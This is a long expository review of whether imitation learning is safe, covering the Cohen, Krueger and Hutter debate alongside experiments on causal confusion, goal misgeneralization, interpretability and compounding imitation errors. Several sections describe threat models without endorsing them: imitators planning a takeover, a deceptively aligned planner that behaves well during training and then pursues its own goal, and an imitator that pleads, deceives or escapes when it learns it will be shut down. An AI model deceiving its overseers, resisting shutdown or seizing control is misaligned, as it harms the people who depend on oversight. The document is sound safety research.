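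A real record would contain far more than three decisions. A forty-year-old who cares about nothing beyond the next ten years will turn down an excellent pension, and even one such refusal is evidence of a ten-year horizon. People make choices like this all the time, so a network trained on a complete record would probably learn how far ahead they look. It would be harder to learn whether there is a point at which people have enough. If people would stop wanting more once they owned half the world, no recorded choice would show it, because nobody has come close to owning that much.

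Krueger had doubts about the argument. The person may know things that the AI doesn't, and the network may then arrive at a very different solution that involves no human-like planning. The errors may be harmless. Developers could also use only kinds of model that can't plan. Krueger expressed "a significant amount of uncertainty" about how much the issue matters.

### How the record counts against a ruthless planner

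Cohen's answer to Krueger treats the imitator as a scientist weighing hypotheses about the person it imitates. For every possible goal, there is a hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner pursuing it. For most goals, a planner that powerful would take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The imitator never sees people do that, so Cohen expected the data to eliminate all of these hypotheses at once. A hypothesis that people plan with ordinary human ability but pursue slightly wrong goals might survive, but Cohen did not think it dangerous.

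The shopkeeper example shows the strength and limits of this answer. Suppose simplicity makes the planner with no limit a million times more probable than the ten-year planner at the start. Suppose also that whenever the two disagree, the ten-year planner gives the shopkeeper's actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. Each disagreement then moves the odds by a factor of 90 towards the ten-year planner. Four disagreements are enough to make it the more probable of the two, since 90⁴ is about 66 million. But decisions on which the planners agree barely move the odds, if at all, however many there are.

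Krueger called this "a very good argument" but wasn't sure how decisive it was. Krueger suggested that a deep network often seems to learn through a series of "aha" moments, each giving it a more general explanation of the data, rather than by weighing hypotheses as an ideal statistician would. The network might learn to plan in one of these moments and learn the human restrictions on planning only later. That would leave a dangerous period in which it plans but doesn't yet plan like a human, "warts and all".

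Such a period would matter mainly if developers used the half-trained network or gave it some way to act during training. Further training might not end it. A planner with odd goals could reduce its imitation error either by acquiring goals closer to human ones or by keeping its goals and getting better at working out what a person would do.

### Cohen and Hutter's answer to Krueger

Cohen returned to the dispute in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, written with Marcus Hutter and published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They argue that a takeover ending in extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, and they think this puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. Training an imitator is a powerful search for a system that is indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target, so anyone who claims the search would end in extinction needs to justify every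 step leading there.

They go through six such stories, including Krueger's. In their version of Krueger's story, "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". At some point, the imitator finds that the simplest description of certain human actions is "the best way to accomplish X". In similar situations it then does whatever would be best for X, which typically means first taking control of humanity so as to use all available resources.

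Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to model the whole data set, and that it would be "curiously cumbersome" to suppose that people act like people in most contexts but switch to perfect planning in a few special ones. They also deny that any human action looks like perfect planning in this sense. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is being thorough, which is easy to tell apart from conquering the world to make sure the paper turns out well. In their view, the argument takes competence to mean ordinary good work when the imitator is matching the data, but total control when the imitator acts.

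They consider a version closer to the shopkeeper, in which the imitator learns a wrong explanation that a small change would correct. They answer that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change, because training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data.

This works only if the edit improves the fit. The planner with no limit applies one rule in every context, and that rule is shorter than the correct one. Adding the ten-year limit would not reduce the error on the three recorded decisions, so training on them would not favor adding it. Cohen and Hutter's argument is strong for limits that affect what people ordinarily do, which include laziness, impatience and most kinds of contentment, but it is weaker for limits that nobody has ever reached.

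The absence of takeovers is also weaker evidence against boundless ambition than it seems. A boundlessly ambitious planner with ordinary abilities wouldn't attempt a takeover either, since it would fail. Everyday behavior, such as going on holiday or retiring once one has enough, is better evidence.

### Planners hidden inside the imitator

In several of the other stories, a part of the network has its own goals and takes over the network's behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning about how to achieve a goal must contain the ability to reason that way. The worry is that the part with this ability would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its own goals.

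Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part is a calculation that takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do, and outputs a plan. Suppose it works out which keystrokes would get some computers manufactured by sending emails and paying suppliers. No computers get made, because nobody has sent the emails. Calculating the plan would also carry it out only if the part were planning which values to write into its own computer's memory, and imitating a person never requires that.

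This seems right about an imitator while it is deciding what to do. But if someone has connected its outputs to a real email account, its final plan does get carried out. Safety then depends on how well it imitates people, because the plan has to be one that a person would make.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting well involves choosing what to think about, and that the part of a predictor that makes these choices, whose goal is accurate prediction, might take over the world to get more computing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. It may know a great deal about the Earth, because it helps to predict people who live there. But a model in which its choices also affect the Earth would be more complicated without explaining any more of what it had observed, so it is unlikely to adopt one.

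In 2016, Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a deliberate error when it would benefit them most. Cohen and Hutter think a simpler hypothesis fits just as well, that the data came directly from one of the worlds those beings were choosing from.

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an AI that seems to be in a story about a superintelligence and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that the AI would be imitating a human author, and that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the plot would not come true even if what the author typed went straight to the internet.

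The hardest case is *deceptive alignment*, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimisation. Suppose a planner hidden in the network understands that training will change it if the network imitates badly. It makes the network imitate people perfectly during training, so the network's outputs are identical to an honest imitator's. Once training ends, the planner pursues its own goal.

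Cohen and Hutter doubt that the planner would have the beliefs this requires. It would have to think of itself as something that lasts beyond the next adjustment of the network's parameters, although its task doesn't call for that. They also argue that it couldn't protect itself. Since the outputs are correct, some other part of the network must be working out what a person would do, and the planner only approves the answer during training. "A rock could do that", they write. Training would tend to replace the planner with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. If the two parts share parameters, the planner's abilities should fade from lack of use, much as a network that could recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if its training continued with pictures alone.

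They say this last argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built. It is a claim about inductive bias, that is, about which of two equally accurate solutions training would favour. It suggests that a deceptive planner is unlikely, but only experiments on trained networks could show how unlikely.

### Power that nobody has held

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument combines a claim about takeover with a claim about extinction, and the takeover claim is much weaker. No human has ever been able to take control of humanity, so the fact that none has done so is very little evidence of what people would do if they could. An imitator with ordinary human abilities would be safe because, like ordinary people, it would fail if it tried to take over, but that is reassuring only as long as it doesn't become more capable.

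There is some indirect evidence about what people want. Most people who come into a few million pounds don't gamble them on the chance of a few trillion, which suggests that the desire for more tends to level off. But many people seek money and power for as long as they can get them, and some rulers with nearly absolute power have killed millions. A network would have to extrapolate from these cases to a person in charge of the whole world, with no recorded example to correct its mistakes.

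The claim about extinction needs less support. Anyone who let humanity die would lose their family, their friends and everybody who might admire them, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very badly. But a tyranny that killed nobody would also be a disaster, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't rule it out.

Both claims depend on the premise, stated almost in passing, that an advanced imitation learner "will likely imitate humans well". Training tests this only in recorded situations, and an imitator's own actions can lead it into situations that were not recorded. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that a single mistake can lead to completely different events, and they prove a safety bound for a cautious imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. Cohen's original plan would have put its copies in unfamiliar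 circumstances from the start, because no one has ever thought many times faster than everybody they deal with, or worked in an organisation staffed by thousands of copies of themselves.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion applies only to pure imitation. They think long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible pose a serious extinction risk, and they urge regulators to restrict those systems without burdening imitators. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover today's leading language models, which Cohen and colleagues class as reinforcement learners.

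### Faithful copies of flawed people

Even a perfect imitation might not be safe. Leike and colleagues wrote of imitating *aligned* human behaviour, but a complete record of human behaviour also includes the unaligned kind. People lie to avoid embarrassment, cheat when they expect to get away with it, and fight when somebody tries to kill them. An imitator that learned its operators were about to switch it off might respond as a person would, by pleading, deceiving them or trying to escape.

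A network trained on the writing of millions of people also learns to imitate all of them, and the context determines which kind of person it imitates. Suppose one person in a thousand would abuse access to a stranger's bank account. A customer who hires one assistant will very probably get an honest one. If a network with the same access imitates a randomly chosen person for each of a million customers, about a thousand customers will get an imitation of someone who would abuse that access. Users can also deliberately change the context, and developers can't anticipate every context that would lead the network to imitate somebody malicious.

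Human vices may also do more damage in a machine. A swindler can talk to only so many people in a day and has to worry about prison, while a network that imitates a swindler can run many copies at once, draw on far more knowledge than any one person has and use software tools faster than any person could. So even if the network imitates each individual accurately, the whole system may have more than human powers.

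Cohen's plan addresses some of this by copying only happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. But a few households provide a much smaller record than all of humanity, so more situations are missing from it. Someone also has to decide which people are worth copying, which is again a judgement about values.

Even a perfect copy of a person can do things the person would not endorse. The diner who ordered fruit but took cake from the trolley may regret it, and a perfect copy would take the cake too. A perfect copy of a typical person would also give the wrong answer to a question that most people get wrong. A complete record would include people's regrets and their criticisms of one another, so a network could learn to predict what they approve of as well as what they do. Developers could then train it to do whatever people would approve of, but Cohen and Hutter's argument would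 not cover that network, because it would no longer simply be copying people.

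## Experiments on networks that fit the data by another method, 2019 to 2026

Cohen, Hutter and Krueger argued mostly from principle about which solutions training would favour. Other researchers have trained networks on tasks where they already knew the intended method, then compared it with what the networks had learned. Most of the tasks are small, such as video games, sums and planetary orbits. None involves human values, but the experiments show how readily a network fits its data by a method other than the intended one, and when this changes its behaviour.

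### An imitator that brakes for the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. The paper introduces the problem with an imaginary example in which two networks learn to drive by copying a person. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

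Training doesn't catch this because the rule "brake if the light is on" is almost always right on the recorded data. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second for an hour, and the driver brakes 60 times. The rule is wrong only on the frames where the driver starts or stops braking, which is 120 frames out of 36,000, so it is right 99.7 per cent of the time. Once the network is driving, though, its own actions control the light. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

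De Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate computer-generated demonstrations of five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. Some imitators could also see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the imitators had almost no error on demonstrations kept out of training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the imitators that could not see the previous action approached the expert's score, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the imitators that saw the symbol played worse despite having lower error on the demonstrations.

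An earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, which used a realistic video game, shows the same pattern. Some of its networks received the car's past positions as well as the current view.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving kept back from training | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

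The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favour the networks that had less information.

This complicates the idea of a complete record, which would include the pleasure people feel after returning a wallet. A network that received this feeling as an input could learn to return wallets only when the feeling was present. It would then keep every wallet it found, because the feeling comes only after a wallet is returned. Removing the feeling from the inputs would help, but somebody would first have to know that it was an effect of the decision and not a cause.

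De Haan and colleagues find the causes by experiment. If someone switches the brake light on by hand, the human driver doesn't brake, so the light can't be what the driver responds to. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, then ask the expert about situations where the network's actions differ most from one set to another. They report that this takes orders of magnitude fewer questions than the standard method of consulting an expert. If no expert is available, they try the sets out and keep those that earn the most reward. Neither would work for a finished record of human life, because most of the people in it could not answer further questions and nobody has a reward to score the sets with.

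The problem is still common in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Its examples include driving networks that receive the car's speed as input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot controllers that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix or substantial further work from the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

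These results show that low error on recorded behaviour is poor evidence that an imitator will imitate people well once its own actions affect its later inputs, even on ordinary roads. They don't refute Cohen and Hutter's premise that an advanced imitator will imitate people well, since these imitators were far from advanced.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent was trained to play CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent was still skilful at getting through the levels, but it generally ran past the coin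 to the end.

The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Even the agent that had only ever found coins at the end of a level missed fewer of them than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so it had probably also learned a weak preference for coins.

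The 2 per cent result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a good enough record will fix the problem. It suggests that a few cases of a full wallet on an empty street might be enough to separate the owner rule from the exposure rule. A maze experiment in the same paper is less encouraging. An agent learned to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

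The likely reason is that going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, whereas an agent that ignores a randomly placed coin may lose the whole reward. If so, examples that contradict a wrong goal correct it quickly only when pursuing that goal earns little reward in them.

The researchers also looked at the two parts of the CoinRun agent. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. If the actor had been aiming for the place with the highest estimates, it would have stopped at the wall. It went through and kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. Training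 with a correct reward had produced two different wrong goals in one agent, and nobody could have told them apart on the training levels.

In another maze, agents earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. People do something similar when they keep saving long after they have enough to live on. A network trained to imitate people might learn to save without learning the purposes behind it.

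All these agents learned from rewards, so none of them shows an imitation learner pursuing the wrong goal.

### What an earlier goal leaves behind

The inductive bias that decides between two such goals is hard to predict. In another test from the CoinRun paper, the researchers trained agents to find a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents took the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. The agents that Brown and Young trained in 2026 usually followed shape instead. The two tasks were very similar, since both teams trained agents on images of mazes, but a rule such as "networks prefer shape" would have failed on one of them.

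Brown and Young also tested what happens when an agent is trained on one goal and then on another. They trained 12 agents on a single object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them on either the same object or a different one, which made 108 agents in all. Each round of training lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs.

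The ranking that predicted the agents' choices gives every object a score. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An object that scores 1 point more than another wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 points more wins 88 per cent. Random preferences wouldn't fit such a formula, because A could beat B and B beat C while C beat A. The good fit means the agents' preferences were fairly consistent.

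Agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after a second round of training that had nothing to do with those features. If both goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

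This can happen in a simple model where an object's value is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. Training on an object adjusts its two weights equally until they sum to 1.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After further training on red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the second round begins, a red diamond is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so there is less left to learn about diamonds. The weight for crosses doesn't change, because no crosses appear. At the end, a red cross is worth 1.25 and a red diamond only 1, although the second round used only red diamonds. If the rounds were reversed, the red diamond would be worth more. Brown and Young's own model is similar. It predicts an agent's preferences from a few quantities that each round of training shifts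 towards satisfying the new goal.

Developers also train chatbots in stages. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, post-training would leave many of the values from pretraining in place, and the model would learn least from it where it already behaved well for some other reason. Brown and Young worked with small networks in a deliberately simple setting, so this is only a hypothesis about language models, though other researchers have found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a language model's behavior broadly.

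### How language models add

The maze agents' behaviour gives only indirect evidence about their methods, but researchers can also examine a network's internal calculations directly. Addition is a convenient test because the method taught in schools is familiar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. One path through the network estimates the total, another works out the last digit exactly, and the network then combines the two results.

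A rough estimate is enough, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. The explanations it learned don't describe how it gets its answers. This is a real example of the separation that the wallet case raised as a possibility, where a network uses one part of its machinery to predict a person's sympathy and another to choose the action.

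Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each one all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. Inside each model they found that a number a corresponds to a position along a line together with positions on four dials, which they describe by

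a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The dial with T = 10 shows the last digit, and the dial with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. To add 59 to 36, the model in effect turns each dial. The dial with T = 10 moves forward nine places from 6 to 5, and the dial with T = 100 moves from 36 to 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses these quantities, Kantamneni and Tegmark altered its internal state during a calculation. For example, they could give it 20 + 59 and replace its state for 20 with the state their formula gives for 36. If the model relies on the dials, its answer should shift towards 95. At the best point in the network, the formula produced 86 per cent of the shift caused by copying in the model's entire real state for 36. A formula with powers of a and no dials produced 37 per cent.

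The dials describe some other tasks less well, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival account, in which particular neurons apply a collection of rules of thumb. Researchers can therefore disagree about how a network does simple addition even when they have full access to it. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of what its model computes, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

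How a model adds doesn't matter to someone who only needs the total, provided the total is right, but it may affect which mistakes the model makes. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, whereas an error on one of the dials would give other wrong answers. These studies don't show that the models add differently from people, since people doing mental arithmetic also round and adjust, and neither study looked at brains.

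The false explanation matters more, because people who want to know what a network values will be tempted to ask it. A network could say that it returned the wallet because of the owner's loss, since a person would say that, even if something else had determined its choice. Armstrong and Mindermann proposed assuming that people usually mean what they say about their likes. That may be reasonable for people, but the addition example is a reason not to assume the same of networks.

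### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't solve. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

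Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had never encountered, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that already used forces to predict positions should learn this from a few examples. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

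The researchers repeated the test on a larger scale with 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's outputs. The program found a different law in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search found the correct law every time. This kind of search always returns some formula, so the results are better evidence that the network had no consistent law of force than that it had five strange ones.

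The researchers found something similar in networks they had trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. Predicting the next move had required only knowing which moves were legal. A network trained to predict people's moral verdicts might likewise represent only the features of a situation needed to predict those verdicts, and do badly on a question that depended on other features.

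Vafa and colleagues judged the network by how it learned new tasks and didn't examine its internal calculations. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined them in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) and traced part of the failure to the way coordinates were encoded. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't calculate distances or forces without a good map of positions.

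Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions their networks could use on a simpler version of the task, with one planet and ordinary numbers for the coordinates. A network that received only the last two positions represented the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). A network that received the last 100 represented the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). So networks trained on the same orbits learned a method like Newton's or a method like Kepler's, depending on how many past positions the researchers let them use.

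The Kepler-like method also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training selects for low error, so it would not favor replacing this method with Newton's force-based one. If a spacecraft fired its engine, however, the ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would be wrong, while a network that used only the last two positions could predict its path again as soon as the engine had stopped. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based method would work in radically new situations, but they didn't test this.

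The orbit studies support the premise that the method a network learns depends on its inductive bias as well as on the data. They don't support the claim that networks generally fail to learn the true process, since Liu and colleagues needed only a small change for a network to learn it.

### Different weights, shared computation

Some evidence suggests that networks are less arbitrary than these cases imply. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for the smallest part of a network's internal activity that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. The network can still do the task if it keeps only that part, and its performance drops to about chance if that part is removed.

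Schiffman first trained three small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of four symbols in which each symbol affects the probabilities of the next. The networks started from different random numbers and ended up with almost entirely different parameters. Each network represented its current state with 64 numbers, but its predictions depended on a combination of only three. These combinations lay in almost entirely different directions in the three networks, yet they carried nearly the same information, with correlations of about 0.99. They also reproduced the main features of the process Schiffman used to generate the sequences.

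The same approach worked on six language models from different developers: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The largest had over 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. In each model, a single direction in its internal activity controlled whether it predicted a singular or plural verb. Given "The key next to the cabinets", one model gave "is" a probability of 0.51 and "are" 0.06. When Schiffman reversed that direction, "is" fell to 0.01 and "are" rose to 0.75. The models' positions along this direction were also correlated, at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

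This supports the hope that a network trained on human behaviour will recover the process behind it. If very different networks keep arriving at the same computation, the data must greatly narrow the range of computations they could learn. Schiffman suggests that the shared computation may reflect the process that generated the data, which for human text is human thought.

There are two reasons for caution. All six language models are transformers that learned to predict text written by people, so their agreement may reflect what they have in common. Pocket calculators from different makers all add in binary, but that isn't evidence that people do. Only a comparison with brains can establish whether networks agree with them, and researchers have attempted one with Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices. The tasks also leave little room for different methods. Making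 verbs agree requires keeping track of whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas people can return a wallet for many reasons.

Networks also differ more on a slightly harder task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Schiffman found that all six models did this through small sets of directions at two points in the text, and that the link between the two points carried over from one model to another with some loss. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compared GPT-2 models with a different family, Pythia, on the same kind of sentence. Its measure is near 1 when two models' methods cannot be distinguished using their internal representations. The measure averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them.

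These results conflict less than they seem to, because Schiffman didn't test Pythia and the two studies used different measures. Whether two networks "do the same thing" also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Two calculators can follow the same method with different wiring, and Schiffman treats most differences between networks as differences in wiring.

### Two systems that no outside test can separate

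He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They built two systems out of four simple units, each either on or off. A unit switches on when an odd number of its inputs are on, with occasional random errors. In one system the units feed back into one another, and in the other they form a one-way chain. If someone sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both systems produce each output with the same probability, so no number of such tests could tell them apart.

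Recording a single internal unit is enough to tell the systems apart. He and colleagues calculate that about 17 recordings give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system, and about four are enough if the recordings cover all four units. But experimenters who leave one unit unrecorded cannot answer some of the researchers' questions about such systems, however many recordings they take.

He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every network with feedback has a one-way twin whose output matches its own at that delay. The match holds only at that delay, so a test at another delay might distinguish the two systems from outside. The difference has no practical effect if only the output at the chosen delay will ever be used, which is the situation Cohen and Hutter's argument requires. But someone who wants to know whether a system has values, and not just whether it acts on them,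 can't assume that the twins are alike.

The same study looked at ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The runs differed only in their random starting points. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the trained models were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate. The researchers counted how many attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, were needed to carry the answer. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and in the remaining run the smallest set they found had five.

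The method also kept changing within a single run. In the most closely followed run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of sentences that the best single head could handle fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. Developers who examined a model's internals and then trained it further would have to examine them again, even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

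### When a simple shortcut beats an accurate answer

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), tries to connect these findings to alignment. It argues that developers try to align AI systems mainly by choosing the training data. In its account, the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and those structures determine how the network behaves in new situations. Developers control only the data and understand the later steps poorly. Networks that match the same data by different methods can therefore generalise differently. The paper concludes that testing behaviour can't be enough to show that a widely used, general system is safe.

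They add a mathematical argument that training may favour a simple, slightly wrong solution over an accurate but complicated one. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies how an ideal statistical learner divides its confidence among the solutions that a network could represent. Suppose the simple solution makes d more error per example than the accurate one, and is simpler by an amount c. After n examples, the odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly given by

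log(odds) ≈ c log n − d n

The first term rewards simplicity and grows slowly. The second penalises errors and grows in proportion to the data, so if d is above zero it eventually outweighs the first and favours the accurate solution.

The number of examples needed for the accurate rule to overtake the shortcut depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose c = 10 and each failure adds 1 to the error. If the exposure rule for wallets fails in one recorded case in a thousand, then d = 0.001 and the accurate rule overtakes it after about 117,000 examples. If it fails in one case in 100,000, that takes about 16.6 million examples. If it never fails in the record, d is zero and the accurate rule never overtakes it. More data then strengthens the simple rule's lead, because doubling the record multiplies the odds in its favour by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This fits the game results, where a wrong goal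 persisted when it hurt the agent's performance only slightly.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to count against alignment, because human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that handles most of them would be simpler. One weakness in the argument is that the formula describes an ideal statistical learner, not gradient descent, although they cite an experiment in which a transformer moved from a simpler solution to a more complicated one much as the theory predicts. Another is that the simpler solution in that experiment generalised, while the complicated one had memorised its examples. Nobody has measured whether the shortcut is simpler than human values.

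Networks that compute differently can still generalise similarly, so the claim that different computation leads to different generalisation is also too broad. Schiffman's small networks had unrelated parameters but behaved alike. The Pythia-160m runs used different numbers of attention heads, with only small differences in accuracy. Similarly, a calculator that turns dials is as useful as one that carries digits. In both experiments, the networks used the same facts about the input but processed them differently.

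A difference in method changed behaviour when it affected which facts a network relied on. The driver relied on the brake light instead of the road, and the CoinRun agent relied on the direction of travel instead of the coin. Each network appeared to work until the two facts stopped occurring together. The orbit network is an intermediate case, because its method worked for predicting orbits and failed only when the researchers gave it a different task. If this pattern holds for values, a network that acts as a person would needs to respond to the same features of a situation, such as the owner's loss, even when other features change, but it doesn't need to work like a brain.

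Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning has advanced this far with little theory. They answer that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to dangerous pressures. The CoinRun result gives the objection some support, because moving the coin in one level in fifty fixed most of the problem without any theory. But the researchers had designed the levels, so they knew the coin had always been at the end. Developers who train a network on human behaviour would first have to find out which features go together in the data, then find or create cases that separate them.

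## Guarantees for a system that matches human outputs, 2021 to 2025

Developers wouldn't need to find out which features a network relies on if someone could prove that it would act almost exactly as a person would. Such a proof would hold whatever algorithm produced the behaviour. It is hard to obtain because it must cover situations that the network's own actions lead to.

### How small errors add up

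Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of someone who always stays in the middle of the lane, and then it drifts slightly to the left. No recording shows a car in that position, so the network's next move is less reliable and it may drift further. This can happen even if the network relies on the right features, unlike the network that braked in response to its own brake light.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let ε be the probability that the imitator makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations that the expert meets. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as

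T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes. If no mistake led to another, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal reason for the square in the bound. The imitator makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it gets all T − t + 1 remaining steps wrong, including step t. Multiplying the two and summing over every t gives an average of about 4.9 mistakes in the example, roughly half the bound. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000 mistakes, one for every step, so it no longer rules anything out.

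Ross and Bagnell also found training methods that reduce the figure to about Tε when mistakes are recoverable. The expert controls the task at first and the network gradually takes over, so the expert demonstrates what to do in situations the network's actions have caused. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a simpler method. The imitator acts, the expert labels each situation the imitator reached with the right action, and the imitator trains on all the labels collected so far. They used it to train programs to play a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

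Their paper states the improved bound more exactly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches and u is the most loss that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1. If recovery takes ten steps, u is 10 and the bound is 1. If one mistake ruins the whole task, u is 100 and the bound is back to 10. The improvement therefore disappears for irreversible mistakes, which include every catastrophe that Cohen and Hutter discuss.

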